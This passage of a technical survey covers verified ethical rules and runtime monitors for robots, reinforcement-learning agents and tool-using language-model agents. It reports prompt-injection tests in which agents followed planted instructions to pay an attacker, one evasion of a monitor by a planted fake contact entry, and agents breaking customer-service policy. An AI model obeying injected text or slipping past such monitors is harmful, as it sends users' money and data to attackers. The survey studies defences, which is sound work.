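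- missing rules, which leave a condition that nothing can satisfy or a conclusion that leads nowhere
- contradictory rules
- rules that go round in a circle
- redundant rules

It found none. The graph they describe starts with only one of the nine combinations of severity and mental condition, a mild illness and a good mental state, so by itself it is weak evidence about the other eight. However, it is easy to check by hand that each of the nine has exactly one rule.

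Dyoub and Lisi then compared the rules with a reference model, which is meant to come from medical experts, and found a serious gap. According to the reference model, the robot should accept a refusal only if the long-term consequences are also minor, but the robot's rules didn't include long-term consequences. The search for structural mistakes couldn't have found this gap, because a rule set can be complete and consistent while leaving out something important.

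After adding the missing rule, Dyoub and Lisi tested two cases with numbers. The program calculates how true a conclusion is by multiplying the truth value of the rule's least true condition by the rule's certainty. If the illness is severe to degree 0.9, the mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, and the rule's certainty is 0.9, the risk is high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, above the required 0.7. In the other case, "try again later" reached only 0.64, so the rules failed. According to their formula, they should also have multiplied this result by the last rule's certainty of 0.8, which gives 0.51, but the rules fail either way. They have so far implemented only the part that calculates the risk, and their twelve rules about one patient don't show how well the method would work with a hospital's full set.

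### Which duties does a car have?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use model checking to check whether a self-driving car's controller has a particular duty. In Horty's logic, an agent's duties depend on the value of its possible futures. A designer who gives the car a utility function therefore also gives it duties, perhaps without knowing which ones.

Their algorithm works on a model of the car with a finite number of states, in which every transition has a weight. It has four steps:

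1. For each action available now, build a copy of the model in which every run starts with that action.
2. Calculate the value of the best and worst runs in each copy.
3. Discard an action if the worst run of some other action is better than its best run.
4. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run of every remaining action satisfies the formula. If so, the car has a duty to make the formula true.

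Take an invented example in which the value of a run is the shortest time to collision that occurs in it, in seconds.

| Action | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 6 |
| Hold speed | 1 | 3 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The algorithm discards accelerating, because even the worst run after braking (2) is better than the best run after accelerating (1.5). If braking and holding speed both keep the car under the speed limit in every run, the car has a duty to stay under the limit. But if a single run after accelerating had a value of 2.5, the algorithm would keep that action and the car would no longer have that duty. It helps a designer to know this before the car is on the road.

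A car can have a duty and still break it, so the designer also has to check what the car does. The car's duties can change as it drives. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if a car ought to make something true at the next moment, it still has that duty when the moment comes, provided it has acted optimally. If it hasn't, the duty may be gone, so the designer should check states that the car reaches only by mistake, as well as the starting state.

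The running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula, so short rules are much faster to check than long ones.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used logic alone to find a gap in Mobileye's driving rules. The rules make a car responsible for avoiding its own collisions, but not those between other cars. A car that keeps braking for no reason may make the driver behind do the same until a third car hits the second. The rules don't require the first car to refrain from this. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so the rules allow a car to help cause accidents between others.

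### What a verified module can still get wrong

AJPF's results cover every combination of beliefs that the engineer allows for, but they don't show that the beliefs are true. They also don't cover the component that proposes the options, so a verified module that receives only bad options will reliably choose the least bad one. For example, Bremner and colleagues' robot uses a rule of thumb to find places to intercept the human, and they think this rule is unlikely to produce the best possible options even in their simple arena.

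Luckcuck calls the difference between an engineer's model and the real world the "reality gap" and says the environment is arguably the biggest challenge from outside the system. Crude models can still be useful. In one study he cites, all but one of 33 software bugs from a robot's field test also appeared in a low-fidelity simulation. This suggests using a model like the 5 by 5 grid to look for mistakes rather than to estimate how often people will get hurt.

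No model checker can work for every agent, even with better hardware. When a forbidden action is added to the end of a program, the new program breaks the rule only if the original finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs. Model checkers avoid the problem by working on programs with a finite number of states, so AJPF suits a BDI agent that chooses between a few plans but not an agent that can write and run its own programs.

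Luckcuck therefore recommends designing autonomous systems with verification in mind. Engineers would use logic-based components for high-level decisions and restrict neural networks to tasks such as recognising objects. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies this idea to a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. A BDI agent makes all the important decisions, and AJPF can check the agent's code in advance without slowing the rover down. If an inspector asked why the rover can't go to a certain place, the agent would attempt the instruction as a dry run and report which rule prevents it. This is a sensible plan for a cautious industry, but the paper presents only a design and leaves building it for future work. The approach also requires engineers to build the decision-making as a BDI program from the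 start, so it offers little help with an existing agent that makes its decisions in a neural network.

A module can pass every check on its implementation and still have bad rules. Bremner and colleagues' robot, like the earlier Nao, walked into danger when the human ordered it to. AJPF had verified that the robot would put obedience above its own safety, but Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the verification didn't show whether these priorities match the values of the people affected.

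## Monitoring robots and reinforcement-learning agents while they run

Model checking works on a BDI agent because its program consists of readable rules. Many robots and game-playing programs have no such rules because they learn by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns a policy, which selects an action in each situation. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Training produces a set of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "do not enter the ward".

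The agent's actions are much easier to test, because a separate module can check each one before the agent carries it out. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, adds that an agent which keeps learning can acquire beliefs and goals that no check before use could have covered.

### How a shield works

A shield is a filter that engineers compute before the agent starts work. It removes actions that would break a rule or could leave the agent unable to avoid breaking one later. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method for reinforcement learning in 2018.

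Take an invented hospital robot that moves between an isolation room, a washroom, a lift and a ward. After visiting the isolation room, it must not enter the ward until it has disinfected itself in the washroom:

□(isolation → (washroom R ¬ward))

Here p R q ("p releases q") means that q stays true until p becomes true, or forever if p never does.

A program first turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that stores only the information needed to check the rule. This one has three states: clean, contaminated and violated. Entering the isolation room changes the state from clean to contaminated, and entering the washroom changes it back. Entering the ward while contaminated changes it to violated, which is permanent.

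The program then combines the automaton with a model of the hospital. In the model, a robot in the lift can choose the ward or the isolation room, but a nurse may call the lift to the ward first. Each combined state pairs a location with a state of the automaton.

Finally, the program works backwards from the violations. It marks "ward, violated" as unsafe, then marks any state in which every action might lead to an unsafe one. "Lift, contaminated" is unsafe because a nurse might call the lift whichever button the robot presses. The program repeats this until it finds no more unsafe states, then removes every action that might lead to an unsafe state.

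| State | Possible actions | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, clean | Lift | Lift |
| Lift, clean | Ward, isolation room | Both |
| Isolation room, contaminated | Washroom, lift | Washroom |
| Washroom, clean | Isolation room, lift | Both |
| Lift, contaminated | Ward, isolation room | None |

No rule forbids a contaminated robot from taking the lift, so a module that checked only the next action would allow it. Once in the lift, the robot could end up on the ward no matter what it did next.

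While the robot is running, the shield only has to look up the current state, which is fast. Building the model is harder. If the engineer forgot to include that nurses can call the lift, the shield would let a contaminated robot take it. Extra rules also make the combined model much larger. Ten rules, each with a three-state automaton, could multiply the number of states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

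A shield has no action to offer a robot that is already contaminated and in the lift. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a module that still chooses an action in such cases. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts and lets Pac-Man eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor's rule forbids eating ghosts, so it conflicts with the game's rewards.

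Before each move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and a list of possible moves. It adds rules that connect the moves to the prohibition, such as "moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the same square". SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, then derives which moves the rules forbid. The supervisor removes those moves, and the learned policy picks the best remaining move.

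If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor supposes that each move in turn is obligatory and calculates

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

It forwards the moves with the highest score. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 games under each of several sets of rules, using a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

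| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

With the basic rule, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 1,740 without it, and won almost as often. In nearly all the violations, Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts, according to the supervisor's logs. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the only other position with no permitted move is a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and scoring the moves when none complied took 45.6 milliseconds.

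The rule about power pellets caused far more trouble, although Pac-Man can win without eating any. The policy had learned without the supervisor, so it kept favouring routes through power pellets. When the supervisor removed the policy's top-ranked move, the next was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man did so until a ghost caught it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tries one remedy, using the supervisor during training as well, on a smaller maze with one ghost.

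The logs also showed a gap in the rules. In an early test, Pac-Man entered a power pellet's square at the same moment as the blue ghost, which became scared and got eaten. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the move broke no rule. The designers could add a rule against entering a power pellet's square when a ghost is near, without retraining the agent.

The supervisor can also handle contrary-to-duty rules. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still, which resembles Forrester's puzzle about the gentle murder. In the single recorded position they show, every move risked eating a ghost, and the supervisor recommended only standing still.

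The score counts all rules equally, which is a serious weakness. If one route breaks two rules about noise and another breaks one rule about hitting people, a robot using this score will choose the second. Ethan avoids this by comparing the worst violations first, and a supervisor could do the same.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor with answer set programming and also tests it on 1,000 games of Pac-Man, so the approach doesn't depend on one theorem prover.

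### Penalties during training

Another way to use an automaton is to attach rewards to it. A "restraining bolt", named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, gives a learning agent extra reward for satisfying a temporal formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that restraining bolts work badly for rules that apply only in certain situations, because the agent also collects the reward whenever the rule doesn't apply.

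Their example is a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, under a rule against cutting wood. If the merchant receives a reward r for every step without a violation, r must be above 103 for obeying the rule to earn more reward than cutting wood. But r must be below 60 for the journey to earn more than staying in one place and collecting r repeatedly, so no value of r meets both conditions.

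Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations instead. In one test, the penalty was 5 points for entering an area with bandits and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when they attacked. The merchant handed over its goods in the first such area, which it couldn't avoid, and went round the second. A duty and its contrary-to-duty rule require this behaviour.

Designers set the penalties by trial and error and had to retrain the agent when the rules changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) addressed both problems by treating each rule as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). An algorithm chooses the weights, designers can rank and update the rules, and the method has formal guarantees about minimising violations. Neufeld (2026) finds restraining bolts attractive because they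 link a precise, understandable rule to something that influences a learning agent.

However, a penalty doesn't block forbidden actions, so an agent can still break the rule if it hasn't finished learning or meets a situation unlike its training. Combining penalties with a filter makes sense because the agent then seldom proposes forbidden actions, and the filter stops any it does propose.

### SLEEC rules for a care robot

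Besides a filter that can stop harmful actions, a care robot needs rules about how to respond to people. SLEEC rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and eat properly.

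Each rule has a trigger and a response: "if the user is ready, deliver the meal". It can also have exceptions, each with its own response. A response may include a delay, or a deadline with a fallback in case the robot misses it. The rule for a patient who isn't ready at mealtime has all of these except a delay:

- If the patient is not ready, remind them to eat.
- Unless they are asleep, in which case wake them gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert a nurse.
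- Unless they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform a nurse.
- Unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert a nurse.

The order of the exceptions matters because the program considers an exception only if all the earlier ones are true. For a patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia, the exception about sleep is false, so the program never reaches the last line and this rule only has the robot remind the patient to eat. Putting the risk of hypoglycaemia in a separate rule would be safer.

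Designers can check the rules for conflicts and redundancy before the robot uses them. Two rules conflict if some situation triggers both and no behaviour can satisfy both. A rule is redundant if every behaviour that follows all the other rules also follows it. Deadlines make conflicts harder to spot. For example, "alert a nurse within 5 minutes" conflicts with "send no alerts for 10 minutes" only if something triggers both at nearly the same time.

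Several tools check SLEEC rules, including SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC. De Sanctis and colleagues translate their rules into an abstract state machine, a formal model that a computer can run. They state which responses are incompatible, such as opening and closing the same door, and simulate the model with random inputs. They separately review the model for contradictory updates and rules that nothing can trigger. Random inputs can miss a rare conflict. None of these checks would show that the hypoglycaemia exception comes too late in the list, because the rule is consistent and every part of it can apply.

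On the robot, the same model enforces the rules. One component turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is asleep". The model works out the required response, and another component translates it into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. Unlike a shield, this system can therefore start actions that the robot had not proposed.

In 750 test cases with simulated conditions, the system always chose the expected response. The expected responses came from the same nine rules, so the tests show that the program applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the rules and thought them mostly clear and correct. But under one rule in the published table, the robot asks permission to keep a door open only if it has already asked.

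The whole process added 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. Evaluating the rules took only 1.7 milliseconds of that. In tests with artificial rule sets, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This matters little for rule sets of a realistic size, since one with 40 rules took about 15 milliseconds. A demonstration on a humanoid robot covered only the exercise rule, and the prototype did not yet implement delays or deadlines.

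### Agents that check themselves

Costantini builds the checks into the agent itself. Her method is for agents written in logical languages, and the designer chooses which properties the agent checks and how often. A check can have four parts, illustrated here with the ward robot's duty to alert a nurse when a patient presses the call button:

- **Events that start the check:** a patient presses the button.
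- **A property that must hold over some interval:** a nurse receives an alert within five minutes.
- **Future events that matter to the check:** if the patient cancels the call, the robot can drop it.
- **A repair if the property fails:** the robot sends the alert again by another route.

This check would detect a missing alert, which a test of each action would not, but only after five minutes. If the designer set the limit at four minutes, the robot could still correct the failure in time.

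Repairs can also change the agent, for instance by replacing one of its software components. Costantini suggests that an agent could refuse to carry out behaviour its designer built in if that behaviour conflicts with ethical rules the agent has learned for the current context. This could correct a designer's mistake, but a badly learned rule could also block good behaviour. The designer should probably mark some rules that learning can't override.

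### Looking ahead and recovering from violations

| Method | Does it look ahead? | Does it need a model of the environment? | Can it handle duties that arise after a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Yes, as far as the model allows | Yes | Poorly |
| Normative supervisor | Only to the next action | No, but it needs rules about what each action counts as | Yes |
| Penalties during training | Yes, through learning | No | Yes, with a separate penalty for each duty |
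| SLEEC enforcement | No | No | Only if the designer writes a trigger or fallback for the violation |
| Self-checking agent | It can take account of expected events | No | Yes, through repairs |

Shields handle broken duties poorly because of the logic they use. Suppose the merchant's rules are "never enter a dangerous area" and "if you are in a dangerous area and under attack, hand over your goods". Any behaviour that satisfies the first rule also satisfies the second, so a temporal formula that combines them is equivalent to the first alone. Once the merchant has entered a dangerous area, the formula is false whatever the merchant does next, so the shield can't use it to choose between actions.

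An engineer could work around this by building a second shield from the second rule alone and switching to it after a violation. Each fallback has to be tested in the situation where it applies. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests a learned agent this way by forcing it to break its main duty and then checking whether it has the fallback duty. In one of the paper's examples, the agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it ought to place an order.

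For a hospital robot, it seems sensible to use a shield to enforce a few critical rules in places that engineers can model well, such as doors and lifts. A supervisor could apply the remaining rules and choose the least bad action when the shield would block every option.

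## Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A company that uses a language model for customer service usually gives it tools, such as functions that look up an order or cancel a booking, and a policy in ordinary English that it is supposed to follow. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a model breaks its policy. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. The airline agent ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, and made 353 calls to tools that change the airline's records. By their count, 234 of these calls broke the policy.

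A tool-call gate checks each call before the tool runs. Most of its parts are familiar from work on robots: specifications in first-order or temporal logic, automatic provers and run-time monitors. Unlike in that work, the rules have to be translated from a prose policy, often by a second language model. The proposed actions are also harder to anticipate, because a language model can propose any call with any arguments, whereas a robot's planner lists a few actions. An attacker can also plant text in an email or web page that leads the model to propose a harmful call, a technique known as prompt injection.

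### From a policy sentence to a verdict

The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation, by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, turns this sentence into a rule in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It names the tools to guard and completes the phrase "block when ..." with a condition from a fixed list.
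3. A program checks whether each candidate could work, and repairs or rejects those that couldn't.
4. A program saves the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

People prepare the list of conditions for each kind of business and the code that checks whether each condition is true. The model doesn't always give the same answer, so NOMOS runs the second pass five times and keeps the rules that appear in most of the runs.

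For the authentication sentence, the model chose the condition "the user has not been authenticated" and applied it to every tool. Two of those tools look up the user ID, which is how the agent authenticates a customer. The rule therefore blocked the only calls that could satisfy it, and the agent could never have used any tool. The third pass found the mistake using a table of which tools can change each condition, and it removed the two lookup tools from the rule. The corrected rule applies to ten other tools.

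Suppose a customer asks to cancel an order, and the agent immediately calls the tool that shows order details. The gate has no record of a successful user lookup, so it blocks the call and returns an error that names the rule and the policy clause. The agent then asks for an email address and looks up the user ID, which the gate allows. Once the gate has recorded the result, the agent can view the order details. Two more rules allow the agent to cancel the order only if it is pending and the customer has confirmed the cancellation. Each decision takes about three microseconds and doesn't use a language model.

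NOMOS has prohibitions, which block a call while a condition is true, and preconditions, which block a call until a condition is true. They differ when a fact is missing. If the gate has no record of a confirmation, a precondition requiring one blocks the cancellation. If it has no record of whether a flight has departed, a prohibition on cancelling flown bookings lets the cancellation through. The compiler therefore uses preconditions where possible for confirmations and authorisations. The gate also allows any call that no rule covers, so a clause that the compiler misses has no effect.

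### Defects in the extracted rules

Only 10 of the model's 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of its 53 for the shop reached the gate. Most of the rest were duplicates, because the policy went through the model five times, so these figures understate how well the extraction worked. Structural defects affected 29 of the airline candidates and 7 of the shop's.

| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Shop |
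|---|---|---|
| The rule blocked the tools that could satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demanded confirmation for harmless lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The rule read an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covered "all tools" for no good reason | 11 | 2 |
| Too few of the five runs proposed the rule | 3 | 1 |
| The rule duplicated another | 42 | 45 |

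Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler without any of the checks on a separate batch of candidates. Eight of the 14 airline rules it produced could not work, and neither could 3 of the 5 shop rules. A larger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules would have blocked all 14 tools because it required authentication, which the airline has no tool for.

The checks only look up names in tables, so they need no theorem prover and take milliseconds. However, the deadlock check examines each rule separately. If one rule blocks the tool that satisfies a second rule, and the second blocks the tool that satisfies the first, both rules pass the check but the agent gets stuck. A model checker that explored sequences of calls would find this deadlock, and with ten rules the search should be manageable.

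Some rules work as programs but misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. To catch such mistakes, NOMOS replays its rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate completed its task. It flags any rule that would have blocked at least 90% of a tool's calls, and the faulty rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

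A less frequent mistake, which blocked legitimate cabin upgrades, went undetected. The airline's policy says customers can't modify basic economy flights but can upgrade the cabin. The same tool makes both changes, so the compiled rule blocked both. The rule Yu and colleagues wrote by hand to measure violations contained the same error, and 10 of the 234 airline violations were cabin changes that broke no other encoded clause.

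### Fewer violations and fewer actions

The gate greatly reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline calls that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop calls that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

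The airline agent made only a third as many record-changing calls with the gate as without it, and the gate refused 226 attempts. An agent can avoid violations by doing very little, so the number of completed tasks matters as much as the violation rate. Completion fell slightly at the shop, but the drop could easily be chance. Completion rose at the airline, which could also be chance when the agent gets a single attempt, but the rise was statistically significant when the agent had to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

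Yu and colleagues counted violations with hand-written rules separate from the ones the gate enforces, so the gate isn't graded by its own rules. However, the hand-written rules cover only 16 airline clauses and 11 shop clauses. The researchers also asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 160 of the calls, and it agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements over the encoded clauses, they attributed 30 to mistakes by Claude, 43 to different readings of the policy and 3 to gaps in their own rules, and left one unresolved.

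The readings differed mainly on whether a customer must confirm each change separately or can approve several at once. If one approval covers everything the agent has announced, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the shop rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. The gate still helps under this reading, but the agent without a gate appears much safer than under the stricter one.

The gate uses the strict reading, which can frustrate customers. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the tool rejected the agent's call because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, but the gate counted the confirmation as used up and blocked the second call. The agent then transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this strictness because a retry can differ from what the customer approved. The gate could instead compare the two calls and accept the old confirmation if the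 flights, passengers and price are the same.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

Blocking a tool call doesn't show the agent how to finish the task. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and a program verifies it before any tool runs.

The plan has to satisfy two kinds of specification. A tool contract states what a tool requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. A policy specification is a first-order formula about the whole sequence of calls. For example, the airline's agent must check that the customer hasn't flown any part of a booking before cancelling it:

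∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The agent may call the cancellation tool only after the "no flights flown" tool has returned "true" for the same reservation. A language model drafts the specifications, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The model writes a plan as a short program: look up the reservation, cancel it if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuse. But the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown.

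SOTERIA translates the plan for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. The translation adds a log of every call and, wherever the plan can end, a claim that each cancellation in the log has an earlier matching check. On the path that cancels RES123, the log contains a cancellation but no check, so Dafny can't prove the claim. The planner receives the name of the failed specification and revises the plan. Dafny also checks that every call meets its tool's contract and that the plan can't get stuck. After eight failed retries, the agent uses the best partly verified plan.

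Checking a SOTERIA agent's plans resembles model checking a BDI agent, since both methods cover every path through a readable program. But a SOTERIA agent writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, while a BDI agent's program stays the same. The plans must be small and contain no loops.

The agent sees the remaining steps of its plan but can depart from them, so a monitor also checks every call against the specifications. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 before making a required check, the monitor blocks the call and points the agent to that check.

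### Complete compliance with incomplete rules

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for the shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and other software. They compared it with an unguarded agent, a guard that asks a language model about each call, and two monitors that enforce written rules. They reported no violations with SOTERIA in any task with any model. No alternative avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark.

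SOTERIA also completed more tasks without violations in every combination of model and benchmark, by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the tests, show how much this depends on what counts as success:

| Tasks completed by Opus 4.6 | Best alternative, ignoring violations | Best alternative, without violations | SOTERIA |
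|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

At the shop, the plan seems to have helped Opus act. Without a guard, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent finished more tasks than SOTERIA but broke rules in most of them. Many of Toolathlon's rules are routine precautions, such as listing a folder's contents before writing a file, so a user might reasonably prefer the unguarded result.

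The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because He and colleagues measure violations with the same specifications that the monitor enforces, so an error in a specification affects both the monitor and the score. They also corrected and added specifications while auditing the results. The published airline specifications contain at least two errors. The policy lets an insured customer cancel only for a reason that the insurance covers, but the specification requires only that the customer have insurance. The compensation formula accepts $100 per passenger for a delayed flight, although the rule it is meant to encode allows only $50.

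More seriously, none of the airline or shop specifications requires the customer's confirmation, because they describe sequences of tool calls and a customer's "yes" isn't a tool call. An agent could therefore score 100% under SOTERIA and still cancel a booking without asking. Missing confirmations were the most common reason for blocking in the NOMOS tests, accounting for 61% of the airline refusals and 84% of the shop refusals.

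Most of the reduction in violations came from the monitor. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini committed no violations in 74% of the airline tasks. Verifying the plan raised this to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification raised the figure only from 54% to 56%. The agents presumably departed from their plans, since Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans when the planner could reuse verified procedures. SOTERIA has a strict mode that allows only the calls in the plan, but the main tests didn't use it.

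The gain in completed tasks is also less certain than the main results suggest. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. SOTERIA completed 50.8% of tasks without violations, and AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA also costs more in conversations. An airline task with Opus cost 80 cents, compared with 32 cents for the unguarded agent.

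### Facts that the model can't supply

A gate needs facts as well as rules, and an agent that has read a malicious email may give it false facts. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the model writes that the customer has approved a transfer, the gate doesn't record an approval.

Yu and colleagues tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The file with the bill also contains a request for a payment to the attacker's account, written to look as if it came from the user. The agent tried to send the attacker $50, but the gate blocked the payment because the user hadn't named the recipient and the recipient wasn't in the account's transaction history.

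In 288 attacked banking runs, 134 attacks succeeded without the gate and none with it. The gate did allow payments caused by an attacker's instructions in 8 runs, because the agent misread the instructions and paid somebody already in the transaction history, which the policy permits.

The same rule blocked the legitimate payment in the bill task, because the correct account number also appeared only in the file. Such refusals cost little in some jobs and a great deal in others:

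| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks, without → with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

A Slack assistant often has to open a link that a colleague posted or write to a channel it found by reading. Attacks use the same kinds of action, so a rule that allows only recipients and links named by the user blocks legitimate work along with the attacks. The losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, but those in office work and Slack are too large to be. AgentDojo comes without policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. They admit that several of the clauses outside banking name the things these attacks target.

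### Monitoring recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested monitors on recordings, without running an agent. They used an existing monitor called MonPoly, which reads formulas in a temporal logic that can refer to particular people, accounts and times. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for a type of risky action. The rule for destructive actions such as deletion is

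□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". The other rules cover switching off protections, spending money, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings.

MonPoly raised an alarm in 1,354 of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%) and in 347 of 483 recordings (71.8%) from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. Two other monitors flagged the same 347 recordings. But MonPoly also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 legitimate AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the last harmful call, early enough for a gate to stop that call.

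The false alarms are mostly due to the recordings. An AgentDojo user sends only one message, at the start, and has no opportunity to approve anything after that. The approval condition is never true, so the formula raises an alarm at every destructive action, and a list of risky tools would work just as well. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 recordings. None of these recordings has timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule like "the user must have consented within the last 24 hours".

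Other recordings show that the gap is avoidable. In 1,039 of the 1,980 conversations in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. But these conversations contain no labelled attacks, and a good test of approval rules needs both permissions and labelled attacks. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for such recordings, including the time, the approval, the source of each fact, and the state before and after each call.

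Rules about particular people and accounts worked better. In the banking recordings, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about spending with one that raises an alarm only if the recipient hasn't appeared in the account data. The share of successful attacks detected fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, but false alarms fell from 11 to 6 of the 25 legitimate runs.

They then attacked their own rule by adding a line to each recording that listed the attacker as an ordinary contact, in the format of a directory entry. This switched off the alarm in 94% of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. Because planted text can look like a tool result, the corrected rule accepts a contact only if it came in answer to a lookup that the agent had made. With this change, the planted line never switched off the alarm, and the rule detected as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms.

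Even a genuine lookup can return data planted by an attacker. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history, and NOMOS would then accept the attacker as a known recipient. They suggest that the policy should distinguish people the user has paid from people who have paid the user. AgentDojo's attacks can't create new transactions, so its results don't show how well NOMOS would block this kind of attack.

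### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Yu and colleagues also describe five other gates. AgentSpec and Progent enforce rules written in small special-purpose languages. ShieldAgent and FORGE work from policy documents, and VeriGuard has a language model write the policy as Python code. NOMOS competes with these systems, so the comparison deserves some caution.

| System | Who writes the rules | What checks the rules | Does a language model take part at run time? |
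|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People or a language model | Accuracy scores for the model's rules | No |
| ShieldAgent | Software that extracts them from policies | No check described | Yes, it reasons about each action |
| VeriGuard | A language model | A program verifier for Python | Yes, it matches the agent's data to the rules |
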